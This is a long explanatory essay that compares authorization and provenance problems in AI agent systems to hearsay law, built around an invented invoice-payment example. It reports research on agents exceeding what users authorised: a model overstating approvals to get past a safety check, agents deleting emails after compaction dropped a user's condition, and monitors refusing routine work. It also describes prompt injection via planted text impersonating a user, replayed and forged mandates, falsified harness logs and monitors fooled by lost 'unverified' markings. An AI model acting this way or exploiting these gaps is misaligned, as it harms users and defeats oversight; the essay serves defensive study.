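where SHA256 is a standard hash function and ‖ means joining the items end to end. If *H* differs from the value inside the signed mandate, someone has moved the mandate to another task or merchant, and the checkpoint rejects it. It then looks up the mandate's single-use number and marks it as spent. The lookup and the marking happen in one indivisible step, so two copies that arrive at the same moment can't both get through.

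In simulations, a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry times stopped none of the attacks, because it had no way to detect reuse. The checkpoint stopped all of them and took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions per second. It needed both of its checks, since one catches redirected mandates and the other catches repeated ones. Google added its own defences against replay in AP2 version 0.2, released in April 2026.

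A single-use number protects Dana only if the payment agent keeps a record of the numbers it has already seen. Ghosh modelled a common standard for signed web requests, with a list of used numbers held in temporary memory. This setup caught 30 of 50 replays. Of the 20 it missed, 10 came after a restart had wiped the list. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports a related problem in several agent frameworks, where an approval can take effect twice if the software returns to an earlier saved state. Dana's company could also pay invoice 2207 twice if it ran two payment agents with separate memories, because each could pay it once.

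### A stolen key and a false parent

A thief who has Dana's private key can write approvals that pass every check until she revokes the key. A thief who steals an agent's key can also lie about who gave that agent its work, which is the problem Liu and Yu address.

Suppose one company runs Dana's assistant and another runs the invoice agent. After a bad payment, an investigator wants to know whether the assistant delegated the job. Liu and Yu compare three ways of recording the link between the assistant (the "parent") and the invoice agent (the "child").

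In a signed linked list, the child's record contains a hash of the parent's record, and the child's company signs that whole record. If anyone later edits the parent's record, the hash no longer matches.

A Merkle chain replaces that hash with one that covers every earlier record. Software hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs until a single value remains. An investigator can then confirm one earlier delegation without collecting all the others, but again only the child's company signs.

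The last structure is a co-signed DAG, or directed acyclic graph, a network whose links all run one way and never form a loop. Here both companies sign the same statement, which consists of

*τ* = (protocol label, SHA256(parent's record), child's record without its signatures).

The thief steals the key of the company that runs the invoice agent and uses it to make it look as though Dana's assistant ordered a fraudulent job. The assistant's record is visible to others, so the thief can hash it, put the hash into a new record and sign that record with the stolen key. A verifier that uses the linked list finds a correct hash and a valid signature, and accepts the record. The Merkle chain fails in the same way, because the thief can recompute its combined hash and neither structure requires the assistant's company to approve the new record.

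The co-signed DAG requires the assistant's company to sign *τ*, and the thief can't produce that signature. If a verifier accepted the false link, the record would have to contain the company's signature on a statement it never signed, so the thief would have had to break the signature scheme.

| Stolen key | What the thief tries to do | Linked list or Merkle chain | Co-signed DAG |
|---|---|---|---|
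| The child's | Claim a parent that never delegated the work | Accepts | Rejects |
| The parent's | Rewrite the parent's record after a child has referred to it | Rejects | Rejects |
| One company's, where it runs both agents | Rewrite the later part of its own chain | Accepts | Accepts |
| Both companies' | Invent a delegation between them | Accepts | Accepts |

Liu and Yu also ran a small live system with a language model, a tool server and separate programs for parent and child. The co-signed version verified all 30 genuine tasks and rejected a false claim signed only with the child's key, while the linked list accepted that claim. Tasks took an average of 813 milliseconds with co-signing, compared with 771 without records. The larger drawback is that the parent's company must be online to sign, and the delegation fails if it doesn't answer.

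The delegation tokens in Dana's example already have this protection, because the assistant signs the record that gives the invoice agent its authority. A thief with the invoice agent's key could request payments of up to $500 from that printing company until the token expired, but couldn't forge a new grant from the assistant. The weakness appears when a child writes its own account of where its work came from.

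### A log that only the agent writes

Investigators often start with an agent's log, and a signature can make that log look more complete than it is. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invented firm that says a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent's log is signed, and each entry contains a hash of the one before, so later edits can be detected if the chain is properly anchored. The log passes verification and lists three emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which a different team runs, lists four such emails from the agent's account.

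They prove that the log alone can't settle the matter by comparing two possible histories. They assume the agent and the team running it may leave actions out of the log but never invent any.

1. In one history, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with approval, and logs both. The firm's claim is true.
2. In the other, the agent also sends email *c* without approval and leaves it out. The firm's claim is false.
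3. The log is identical in both histories, so an auditor who reads only the log must reach the same verdict in both.
4. "True" would be wrong in the second history and "false" would be wrong in the first. An auditor who wants never to be wrong can answer only "undecidable".

Signatures and hash chains don't help with email *c*, because the log has no entry for that email. The gateway's record shows that a fourth email exists, but not who sent it. The agent may have sent it by another route, the log may have lost the entry, or a person may have used the same account. Zhao and colleagues therefore leave that email undecided as well.

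The proof makes it much easier to refute the firm's claim than to support it. One email that the agent certainly sent is enough to refute it, if a complete list of approvals doesn't include that email. Supporting the claim requires an independent record that would have revealed any unapproved email.

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the same weakness on working software. A harness is the program that runs an agent, passes messages to and from the model, and usually writes the log. They made one harness falsify 28 records, leaving out the model's reply in 14 and adding an invented sentence in the other 14. All 28 passed the harness's own hash-chain check, but a separate ledger that recorded the traffic between harness and model exposed every falsification.

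Records can also be wrong when nobody has tampered with them. An unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used harness, lost some of the model's tool calls in 19 of 28 runs. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. They use the legal term "hearsay" for a record supported only by its own writer, which is a different problem from one agent repeating another's words.

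Evidence law more readily allows conclusions from missing records. Under Rule 803(7), a party can use the absence of an entry from a regularly kept business record as evidence that something did not happen, unless the circumstances suggest that the record is untrustworthy. That makes sense for a warehouse whose staff have every reason to log each delivery, but much less sense for an agent's log when the question is whether the agent did something it shouldn't have. If the invoice agent's log shows no second payment to the printing company, Dana should still check her bank statement, because the agent may have made the payment without logging it.

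In another email from the same invented case, the agent sends a document to a press address after a "confirmation" in its chat interface, and the log names the employee who supposedly confirmed. The interface wrote the confirmation itself, so the log entry shows only that the interface recorded an event under the employee's account. Zhao and colleagues cite a draft internet standard under which such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization". The firm's policy requires a permission from its authorization server, a separate system that issues permissions, and the server has none on file for that email. The email therefore breaks the policy even if the employee did click a button.

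If the assistant's log contains "Dana clicked Approve at 10:02", the payment agent should treat that entry as a relayed claim, whether or not the assistant signed it.

### Payment records that don't connect

Several independent parties can each record a payment accurately without their records showing whether anyone authorised it. *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026) gives the example of a person who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The retailer has a record of an order from the customer's account, the agent company has a record of the instruction not to buy, and the payment service has a record of the charge. All three records may be correct, but nothing connects the charge to the instruction.

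The retailer probably saw an access token that the customer may have approved weeks earlier for purchases in general. The token was genuine and current, but the customer had not meant it for this task. The retailer couldn't see that restriction because it existed only inside the agent company's system.

Luitel proposes that the agent company sign a record linking the customer's account, the agent, the task and its limits. The retailer would check those limits before completing a sale. A reference number for the task would appear in every company's records so that an investigator could find the entries that belong together, but the number would not itself give permission. Each company would also keep its records in a form that reveals later changes.

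AP2 covers part of this, since it can show the limits a user approved and what information each company received. It doesn't settle who bears the loss, how long companies must keep the evidence or how to retrieve it. US policy had not closed the gap when Luitel was writing in August 2026. The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill introduced that July, would generally require agents that act for users to keep records of their actions, but would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had proposed to start with agents that work inside a single organisation, which leaves out most shopping agents.

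### Who checks the signature?

A language model normally has a tool check the signature. The tool returns a line of text such as "Signature valid: Dana", which the model reads along with the rest of its input. The model is then relying on a report again, this time from the tool. The invoice agent could write the same line in its own message, and a model that ignores where the words came from might accept it.

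The software around the model can also give it false information. In another experiment by Dai and colleagues, a small program changed the output of failing software tests to "passed" before the model saw it. The false result appeared in both the agent's record and the outside ledger of messages to the model. Only a separate log of what the computer had run revealed the failures, and it did so in all 11 runs with a failure to hide.

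The check becomes binding when it is performed by a gate, which is ordinary software outside the model that blocks an action unless set conditions are met. *HGC* (2026), a design for organisations that use agents from several providers, separates allowing an action from sending it. When the system allows a payment, it creates a right to send that exact request once. Just before sending, the gate checks the authority and the approval again and permanently uses up the right.

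With such a gate, it matters much less whether the payment agent accepts a false message. A fake "Signature valid" might lead the model to request the $4,800 payment, but the gate would check for Dana's signature, find none and block the payment. Each company in a payment also needs to make its own checks, as Aviv and colleagues stress, because a merchant's assurance that it has verified a mandate is just another report for the company that moves the money.

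### Signed facts and signed permissions

All four hearsay dangers remain when the invoice agent signs its claim about the boxes. A defender of the courtroom analogy can point out that in law even an oath doesn't remove them. An affidavit, a written statement that its author has signed and sworn to be true, is usually still hearsay at a trial because nobody can cross-examine a document.

Those dangers mostly don't arise for Dana's signed permission to pay $4,800, because it reports nothing. Someone could steal her key or replay the permission, and both are serious problems. But they affect whether the permission is hers and still applies, and a gate can check much of that without judging anyone's honesty.

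Ghosh's comparison of existing protocols shows the same split. In a model built from the AP2 specification, signed mandates exposed false claims of authority, such as a delegation wider than the original grant, but offered no protection against false claims that tests had passed or that an agent had written a file.

One payment can still involve both kinds of statement, because people give permission based on what they have heard. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) makes this point about an earlier version of AP2, where correct signatures did not make the information behind a mandate trustworthy. If the invoice agent tells Dana that all 40 boxes have arrived and she signs for that reason, the payment agent can rely on her approval, but Dana has relied on hearsay.

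## What if the quoted speaker never existed?

Hearsay law usually assumes that the declarant was real. In the brakes example the mechanic existed, and the court worries that nobody can ask him how closely he looked. The passenger could have invented him, but the hearsay rule doesn't need to deal with that, because the opposing lawyer can ask the passenger in court where the garage was and who else heard the warning. Courts sometimes accept the words of an unidentified person, such as a bystander who called out a number plate, but they still want some evidence that the bystander existed and could see the car.

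An AI agent may read a statement from a fabricated declarant, a speaker who exists only in injected text. Suppose someone hides a paragraph in the printing company's invoice, written as though Dana had typed it, that approves the $4,800. The real Dana didn't write the paragraph and doesn't know it exists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 explains that a successful prompt injection makes the model follow a planted instruction "as if it had come from the user". The planted text can be in a web page, an email or the output of another agent.

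The four hearsay dangers don't apply to Dana here, since she didn't misperceive, forget, misspeak or lie. Instead, the invoice agent mistook the paragraph for a message from her. If it then tells the payment agent "Dana approved $4,800", the payment agent receives the same sentence it would after a real approval.

The paragraph doesn't look like hearsay either, because it reads as Dana's own permission, which would be a verbal act. An agent that had learned to doubt second-hand reports would therefore have no reason to doubt it.

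### One stream of text

A bookkeeper who found a note from "Dana" inside a supplier's invoice would at least know that the note came with the invoice. A language model can tell this less reliably because of the way it receives text.

The application around the model joins the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the model's own earlier output and any tool results into one long sequence of tokens (short pieces of text). It adds markers that show where each part begins and which role it belongs to. These role labels are usually correct. For example, the invoice's text, including the paragraph that imitates Dana, arrives under the "tool" label.

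But the markers are part of the same sequence, and the model processes them the same way as everything else. It has learned in training that text under the "tool" label shouldn't be treated as instructions, but nothing guarantees that the label will outweigh the words that follow it.

People in a courtroom can see whether the judge or a witness is speaking. The model is more like a juror who reads the whole trial as a typed transcript, with the speakers' names in the margin. If a witness's answer were laid out like the judge's instructions, that juror might well overlook the name beside it.

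Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, investigated whether models lose track in this way. They point out that a model can ignore a planted command either because it registers that the text came from a tool or because it recognises a kind of attack it saw in training. The wording shouldn't matter in the first case, but an unfamiliar wording may get through in the second. When the model ignores the command, its behaviour looks the same in both cases, so they examined its internal state.

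### Style against label

For every token, a model computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to work out from those numbers what the model is representing. If they trained a probe for roles on ordinary conversations, they couldn't tell whether it had picked up the "user" label or the way users sound, because a user's message has both.

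Ye and colleagues avoided this by taking passages of ordinary web text and placing each one under five different labels: system, user, tool, the model's private reasoning, and its answer to the user. Since the words were identical under all five, the probe could only learn what the label itself does to the hidden state. For a token *t* with hidden state *h*ₜ, they define

Userness(*t*) = P(user | *h*ₜ),

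which is the probability the probe gives that the token belongs to the user. They define equivalent scores for the other roles.

The first test of the probes used a short conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, the model's reasoning scored 85% as reasoning, while the user's text scored 3%. With every label removed, the reasoning still scored 83%. With the entire conversation labelled "user", the reasoning again scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text. The probes had learned from labels alone but responded to style, which suggests that the model represents "labelled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in much the same way.

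The next experiment is closer to Dana's invoice. Ye and colleagues took 200 real conversations and moved the users' messages under the "tool" label, where an agent would find text from a web page or document. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% across four models, though it would have dropped to about zero if only the label mattered. In one model, it was 87.6%, compared with 99.7% under the correct label, and the probe gave "tool" a probability of only 9.3%. So the label had some effect, but the style of the messages had a much larger one.

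A further experiment tested whether this confusion changes what an agent does. In 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a planted command to send a private file to an outsider. Only the text around the command varied. The attack succeeded in 2% of trials in the group where the command had the lowest Userness and 70% in the group where it had the highest, rising almost steadily in between.

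Versions that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% for Userness. Evidence law is much stricter about such claims of identity. Courts have long held that a caller's statement of who he is does not, by itself, prove who was calling.

Ye and colleagues found that higher Userness predicted more success even among the versions that attributed the command to the user, so that attribution alone doesn't explain the result. The surrounding text might still have made the command more persuasive for some reason unrelated to roles. A bigger limit is that they probed only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters. Larger models may distinguish between roles better, and outsiders usually can't probe the commercial ones.

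### Planted text that arrives from a colleague

The payment agent may never open the invoice, seeing only what the invoice agent sends it. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, measured how often injection works by that route. They built a system of six agents that analysed company filings, with an orchestrator in charge and a compliance agent to check the results. The attacker could plant content that at least one agent would read but couldn't control the agents themselves. At the start, the only protection was instructions telling each agent to reject unauthorised requests.

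The researchers tried 14 kinds of attack with 50 texts each, and counted a success when an agent did something outside its permitted role. The four kinds that travelled through messages between agents succeeded 26% to 36% of the time, with an average of 31%. One of these, in which an agent's output imitated the format of a system message, succeeded 34% of the time. Text planted in documents and other tool results succeeded more often, at 43%, and attacks typed in by a user less often, at 19%.

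The 31% is close to a worst case for old models and should not be used as an estimate for current ones. Paul and Nandy ran the system on three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and reported the highest of the three rates for each kind of attack. They had also revised texts that failed in early rounds.

The comparison between routes is more useful. With the same agents and instructions, text from a fellow agent succeeded more often than text from the user's input. Paul and Nandy attribute this to defences at the edge of a system, which never inspect the messages inside it. Filtering messages between agents for text that resembled instructions left the success rate at 31%. Signing messages and recording their origin cut it to 2.8%, although a deceived agent can still sign a message that is wrong.

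### How newer models do

Recent models resist planted instructions far better than earlier ones. In July 2026, Anthropic reported results for Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark of 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, with possible harms such as a leaked file or an unintended payment. An attacker succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The figures were 0.5% and 5.5% for the company's previous Opus model, and 3.1% and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, but it tested its own models without their extra safeguards, while other companies' public services may have had some switched on.

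A model can look more robust than it is if it has learned to recognise the attacks on a fixed list, so Anthropic also tested Opus 5 against attackers who refine their methods. The table gives the results with extended reasoning turned on.

| What Opus 5 was doing | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with any success | The same with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
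| Writing code | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% of attempts, 4 of 40 scenarios |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 0.25% of attempts, 1 of 14 scenarios |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | No successes |

The safeguards in the last column are programs separate from the model. Some inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and another blocked dangerous actions in the browsing test. The perfect browsing score therefore measures the whole product rather than the model alone.

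It is hard to say whether these models have become better at telling who is speaking or have just learned to recognise more attacks. One result in the same card suggests they have just learned to recognise more attacks. Without safeguards, 0.45% of attempts against Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in the coding test, compared with 29.7% in the browsing test. A general ability to keep track of sources should carry over between settings. But the two tests used different attackers, so the contrast is only suggestive.

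None of these figures covers messages between agents. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to review a draft of the card's alignment section, and the review cited internal reports that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. Anthropic said it plans to study such settings. Until someone repeats Paul and Nandy's experiment with current models, the best evidence about those models comes from tests on tool results.

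Anthropic has released newer models since July. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later system card, resistance to injection improved again, but Mythos 5.1's relative weaknesses included accepting claims of authorisation it could not verify. That would be awkward for Dana, because a model could refuse every order hidden in an invoice and still believe another agent's claim that she had approved it.

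The commentary also reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes overstated what users had authorised in order to get around a safety check or a faulty permission system. The agent exaggerated the approval itself, with no attacker involved.

### How courts deal with forgeries

A defender of the hearsay analogy can reply that courts have always dealt with invented speakers, and that forged letters and impersonated callers raise questions of authentication, not hearsay. Andrea Roth, an evidence scholar at Berkeley, also treats deepfakes (realistic fakes made with AI) as an authentication question in a Berkeley Technology Law Journal podcast.

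Rule 901(a) sets a low bar for showing that an item is genuine, and Rule 901(b) gives examples of how to meet it. Someone who saw Dana write a note can testify to that, or a person who knows her handwriting can identify it. The paragraph in the invoice would be hard to authenticate, because nothing links it to Dana except its own attribution to her, and she would deny writing it.

That answers the doctrinal objection. If the payment agent applied something like Rule 901 before considering what the message meant, it would normally reject the fake Dana at that stage. But generative AI has made the legal test look weak too. Rebecca Delfino, a law professor, warned the federal rule-makers that witness testimony and metadata checks might not catch AI fabrications. Delfino (2025) proposed a stricter procedure in which the judge, not the jury, would decide whether such an item is authentic.

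The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Meeting Agenda* (2026) records work at six meetings on a possible amendment, Rule 901(c). The draft would work in two steps:

1. A party that calls an item an AI fabrication must present enough evidence to support that finding. Merely saying "deepfake" would not be enough to start an inquiry.
2. If the party manages this, the side offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic. This is a higher standard than Rule 901 normally sets.

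The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules explains in its draft note that a witness who vouches for the item would usually not be enough at the second step, because a person with knowledge of the matter may sincerely believe that a deepfake is genuine. The invoice agent could likewise give a sincere account of "Dana's" approval, and questions about its honesty would reveal nothing wrong.

In May 2026 the committee held off on an amendment and kept the draft in reserve, mainly because courts had seen so few cases. Only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a deepfake challenge, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026). The committee also wanted to hear from technical experts first. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium scheduled for October on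 whether the new AI rules are needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 901(c) remains a draft, so the existing Rule 901 applies to deepfakes.

Even if the draft became law, it would be a poor rule for Dana's payment agent. The draft applies the ordinary low standard for admitting an item until an opponent produces evidence of forgery, which makes sense when the opponent has a lawyer and months to investigate. The payment agent has no opponent to challenge a forged approval. It would do better to treat an approval as unproved until something outside the message connects it to Dana, such as her signature or her answer to a direct question.

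Too much suspicion does harm in both settings. The committee's note discusses the "liar's dividend", the risk that jurors who have heard about deepfakes will stop believing genuine recordings. Ye and colleagues describe a similar problem for models. If a model can't tell a user's request from an imitation, it can protect itself only by distrusting that kind of request wherever it appears. It would then distrust Dana's real approval of $4,800 as much as the fake one, and its own view of what is allowed would count for more than her decision.

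### Closer to tampering with a juror

Authentication assumes that reading a document doesn't impair the examiner's ability to judge it. A forged letter can fool a judge, but it doesn't change how the judge applies Rule 901. A language model has to read a message to check it, and a message that quotes a made-up speaker may also change how the model decides.

The best evidence for this comes from another set of experiments by Ye and colleagues, on six OpenAI models from 2025. They planted text that imitated the model's own reasoning, so the invented speaker was the decision-maker itself. The attack succeeded 60% of the time when the text gave an absurd reason for complying with a harmful request, and 63% when the reason was plausible. When another model reworded the text to keep the argument but remove the resemblance in style, success fell from 61% to 10%.

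In these tests, changing the style of the planted reason had a very large effect on the models, while changing its quality had almost none. A jury usually gives an absurd story less weight than a sensible one, and gives a sensible story roughly the same weight however the witness words it. The models seem to have treated the planted text as a conclusion they had already reached, rather than as weak testimony.

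A closer legal comparison is an outsider who tries to influence a juror. The law treats that as a separate wrong from bad evidence, and it can be a crime. In *Remmer v. United States* (1954), someone told a juror he could profit by returning a verdict for the defendant. The Supreme Court held that private contact of this kind is presumptively harmful, and that the government must show at a hearing that it was harmless. Lower courts have since disagreed about how strong the presumption still is.

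The remedies differ too. A judge who finds that a letter is forged excludes it, and the same jury can carry on. If someone has tampered with a juror, telling the juror to discount the outside influence would not be enough, so the judge may question the juror, bring in an alternate or declare a mistrial.

The same reasoning suggests that once a payment agent has read the fake approval, Dana's company would be safer discarding that session and giving the payment to a new one that hasn't seen the approval. Reminding the agent to ignore suspicious text would leave the decision with a model that may already have accepted the approval.

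An attempt to influence someone doesn't always work. The juror in *Remmer* reported the approach to the judge, and Opus 5 resists nearly all the planted instructions in Anthropic's tests, so it would be wrong to treat every agent that has read one as corrupted. Unlike bribing a juror, injection also doesn't require the attacker to find a particular victim first. Anthropic notes that one piece of text on a public page can affect any agent that reads it.

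Developers may also be able to look for tampering more directly than courts can. Federal Rule 606(b) lets jurors testify about outside influence but mostly bars testimony about their deliberations or thoughts. Ye and colleagues could measure role confusion before the model produced any text. They suggest that a mismatch between a text's label and the role the probe detects might serve as a warning, though they haven't tested this as a defence.

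Someone who wants to keep the hearsay analogy could also reply that courts already know evidence can affect the people who hear it. In Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*, Maura Grossman, who studies AI evidence, said that deepfakes can have profound effects on perception and memory, and that judges need a way to keep them from jurors when there is credible evidence of fakery. Rule 103(d) already tells judges to keep inadmissible evidence from the jury as far as practicable.

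This is a good reply, but the protection depends on having two decision-makers. The judge looks at the doubtful item so that the jury doesn't have to. Dana's payment agent does both jobs, so it has already read the paragraph by the time it decides to exclude it.

A system can recreate the division by having one component read untrusted material and another decide. Roth describes a similar precaution in forensic work, called sequential unmasking, in which examiners finish their own analysis before learning of results that might sway them. Dana's company could record the supplier, the bank account and the maximum amount from her own instructions before any agent opens the invoice, so that the paragraph couldn't change those terms.

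The separation fails if the reading agent passes the planted claim along. If the invoice agent's summary includes "approved by Dana", the fake approval reaches the payment agent even if that agent never sees the hidden paragraph. It also arrives without the odd formatting or the link to the invoice that might have exposed it.

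## Does a claim survive being copied, summarised and stored?

A passenger who testifies about the brakes a year later may not remember whether the mechanic said they "are failing" or "might be failing". A program can copy Dana's message repeatedly without changing a character, and the payment agent can compare hashes to confirm that its copy is exact. Of the four hearsay dangers, faulty memory therefore looks like the one that agents should remove, at least for the agents that carry the message, though Dana may still misremember what she read.

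Agents often pass on a summary instead of the copy. The summary can include Dana's approval without the limits she put on it, or a rumour without the word "rumour".

### Why agents reword what they could copy

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent that works for several hours will reach that limit. Its software then usually has a model summarise the session so far and replaces the original text with the summary, which is called compaction. Many agents also have a long-term memory, where a model turns conversations into short notes for later sessions. An agent that hands work to another agent tends to write a new message, because forwarding everything it has read would use up the other agent's limit.

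Rewording a signed message breaks its link to the signature. If Dana signs "Pay invoice 2207, $4,800" and compaction turns this into "Dana approved the printing bill", her signature can't be used to verify the new sentence. Unless the software has kept the signed record elsewhere, all that remains is an unsigned report of a permission that anyone could previously check.

Limits on a permission are especially easy to lose. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". The agent deleted nothing in 100 sessions before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but did not authorise any deletion, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. The summary had dropped the user's condition in 28 of those 30. In one, it had also changed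 the job from suggesting deletions to carrying them out. When the condition was repeated straight after compaction, the agent deleted emails in only 13 sessions, so the missing condition explains much of the problem but not all of it.

In a wider set of tests, summaries kept only 17% of such conditions on average. Wang and colleagues raised this to more than 90% by having a separate program collect the user's conditions and attach them to every summary. Without a similar safeguard, the loss may be permanent. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) notes that much of the text in real sessions is user instructions that exist nowhere else. An agent that forgets a file's contents can open it again, but the instruction "ask me before you pay anyone new" may have appeared only in Dana's chat. Attackers can also exploit compaction, and *Governance Decay* (2026) studies attacks that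 make a summary leave out a legitimate rule.

Some losses are much smaller than a missing sentence. In *Memory Consolidation Flattens the Temporal Shape of User Facts*, Panthi, Yeamin and colleagues (2026) found that all 11 models they tested made changes such as turning "I am working at Corvida" into "The user works at Corvida", which sounds more permanent, when they wrote memory notes. When GLM-5.2 later read the notes, it acted without asking the user on 64% of the "works" notes and 40% of the "is working" notes, though several other models that read them showed no difference. In the same way, "I'm approving the printing bills this week" could become "Dana approves the printing bills".

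### When "unverified" goes missing

Suppose the assistant correctly notes, "Unverified: the invoice agent says Dana approved $4,800", and a summary shortens this to "Dana approved $4,800". Nobody has lied or planted anything, but the summary keeps the claim and drops its verification status, the record of whether anyone has checked it.

Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, measured what this does to a monitor, a model that reads a proposed action and approves or refuses it. Hu wrote 40 risky actions that would be proper with real authorisation and improper without it. One was to approve a $9,800 vendor invoice that had no matching purchase order. Each monitor saw every action in four versions:

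- with no claim about authorisation
- with the note "(UNVERIFIED) Planner-Agent asserts that this action is authorized"
- with the same note cut down to "this action is authorized"
- with the note "VERIFIED: this action is authorized"

The table shows how often six of the eleven monitors approved the risky actions. For the Llama and Qwen models, the figure is the average probability the model assigned to answering "approve". For the other two, it is the share of repeated runs that ended in approval.

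| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Marking removed | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.5% | 49.5% | 87.9% | 93.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |

Once the note no longer marked the claim as unverified, Llama-3.1-8B approved 60% of the risky actions instead of 5%, and Qwen2.5-14B approved 98% instead of 9%. Both models then approved almost exactly as often as when the note called the authorisation verified. For Qwen2.5-3B, any claim of authorisation raised the approval rate from 4% to nearly 100%, whether or not the note marked the claim as unverified. Qwen2.5-3B and the five monitors missing from the table already approved at least 65% of the marked claims,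 so removing the marking could not raise their approval rates as much.

The headline figures combine two effects. The word "unverified" works as a warning, and it can push approval below the level for a request with no claim at all. Hu's measure is the rise in approval when the marking disappears, and it splits into two parts:

*p*(removed) − *p*(unverified) = [*p*(removed) − *p*(no claim)] + [*p*(no claim) − *p*(unverified)].

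For Qwen2.5-14B, the jump is 88.6 percentage points. Losing the warning accounts for 66.2 of them, about three quarters, and accepting the bare claim accounts for the other 22.4. For Llama-3.1-8B, the jump is 54.9 points, with 35.8 from accepting the bare claim and 19.1 from losing the warning. Both parts matter to Dana, but they need different fixes. A payment agent that behaves like Qwen needs to receive the warning, while one that behaves like Llama also needs to stop treating an unsupported claim as a reason to pay.

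The shortened note also lost the name of the agent that made the claim. Hu tested whether naming a source would have been enough, and on Qwen2.5-14B it mostly wasn't. Approval stayed at 87% with the label "requester-reported", compared with 16% for "unverified" in the same test. Only a plain statement that nobody had checked the claim had much effect on this model. Saying that the claim came from someone else was a weak signal, though a reader of hearsay law might expect it to put the listener on guard.

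### A caveat that survives and still fails

Hu then used ordinary software to produce the damaged notes. Summarisers completely lost the unverified status in 10% to 13% of the notes Hu examined, while models that compressed notes for memory lost it in 36% to 90%, depending on the model.

In the full pipeline, a small Qwen model summarised the marked claim, another Qwen model compressed it for storage, and a monitor read the result. Three monitors approved 57% to 81% of the risky actions, up from 0% to 5% with the marking intact.

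However, the intact marking also led the monitors to refuse safe requests. Hu included 16 of these, all routine, such as adding a new employee to a shared calendar. With the marking in place, the three monitors refused 47%, 57% and 100% of them. After the pipeline had processed the notes, they refused none. The marking had made the monitors more cautious about everything, without helping them tell risky requests from safe ones. A company whose agents refused half of all routine work would probably remove the marking.

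To test whether the poor summariser was to blame, Hu replaced it with a better one. The words that expressed doubt survived in 98% of notes, up from 59%, but approval of risky actions fell by only about 10 points, to between 43% and 48% on the two monitors in this test. The better summariser tended to state the authorisation as the main point and put the doubt at the end, as in "is authorized and within policy. Verification not available." A careful human reader would notice the second sentence, but the monitors often behaved as if it weren't there. The rest of the note had also changed, so the position of the doubt may not be the whole explanation.

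### Confident wording and its source

Hu showed monitors claims with and without a warning. *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) varied a claim's wording and stated source separately. In Kwon's test, an agent controls access to company files, and its memory wrongly lists a user called Alice as an administrator when she is a "viewer", the lowest level. The table shows how often three of the five main models gave her access she shouldn't have had.

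| What the memory contained | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flat statement that Alice is an admin | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| The same, attributed to a user | 81% | 79% | 81% |
| The same, attributed to a "system of record" | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Alice is "reportedly" an admin | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| Alice is "probably" an admin | 0% | 40% | 24% |
| Alice is recorded as an admin, but nobody ever verified it | 0% | 0% | 0% |

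The mix of requests in the test determines the 81% figure, so the useful comparison is between rows, and the figure itself doesn't measure any model. A forged "system of record" did no better than a bare assertion, because the bare assertion already got Alice everything an administrator could have. Attribution to an ordinary user made a clear difference on only one of the five models, Claude Haiku 4.5, where wrong grants fell to 47%. Doubtful wording mattered much more, except for "reportedly", which had no effect on four of the five models even though it is about as close as English comes to a label for hearsay.

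Kwon repeated the test with a budget agent whose memory overstated how much money was left. A flat figure, a figure attributed to a user and a figure from a forged system of record all led to the same rate of wrong approvals on every model. Three models also wrongly refused access when the memory falsely described a real administrator as a viewer, so the agents weren't simply inclined to say yes.

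Memory software can add confident wording on its own. Kwon gave two products, mem0 and LangMem, a remark about a broken coffee machine that also mentioned that "Alice made admin last Friday". mem0 stored this as "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026". Kwon describes such remarks as hedged, but this one is only casual, so it mainly shows that the speaker and the setting are lost. A smaller test of a third product, Zep, is better evidence that doubt is lost too. Zep stored claims that began "Rumor has it" as fact for 11 of 12 people, though it never did this to claims with "probably".

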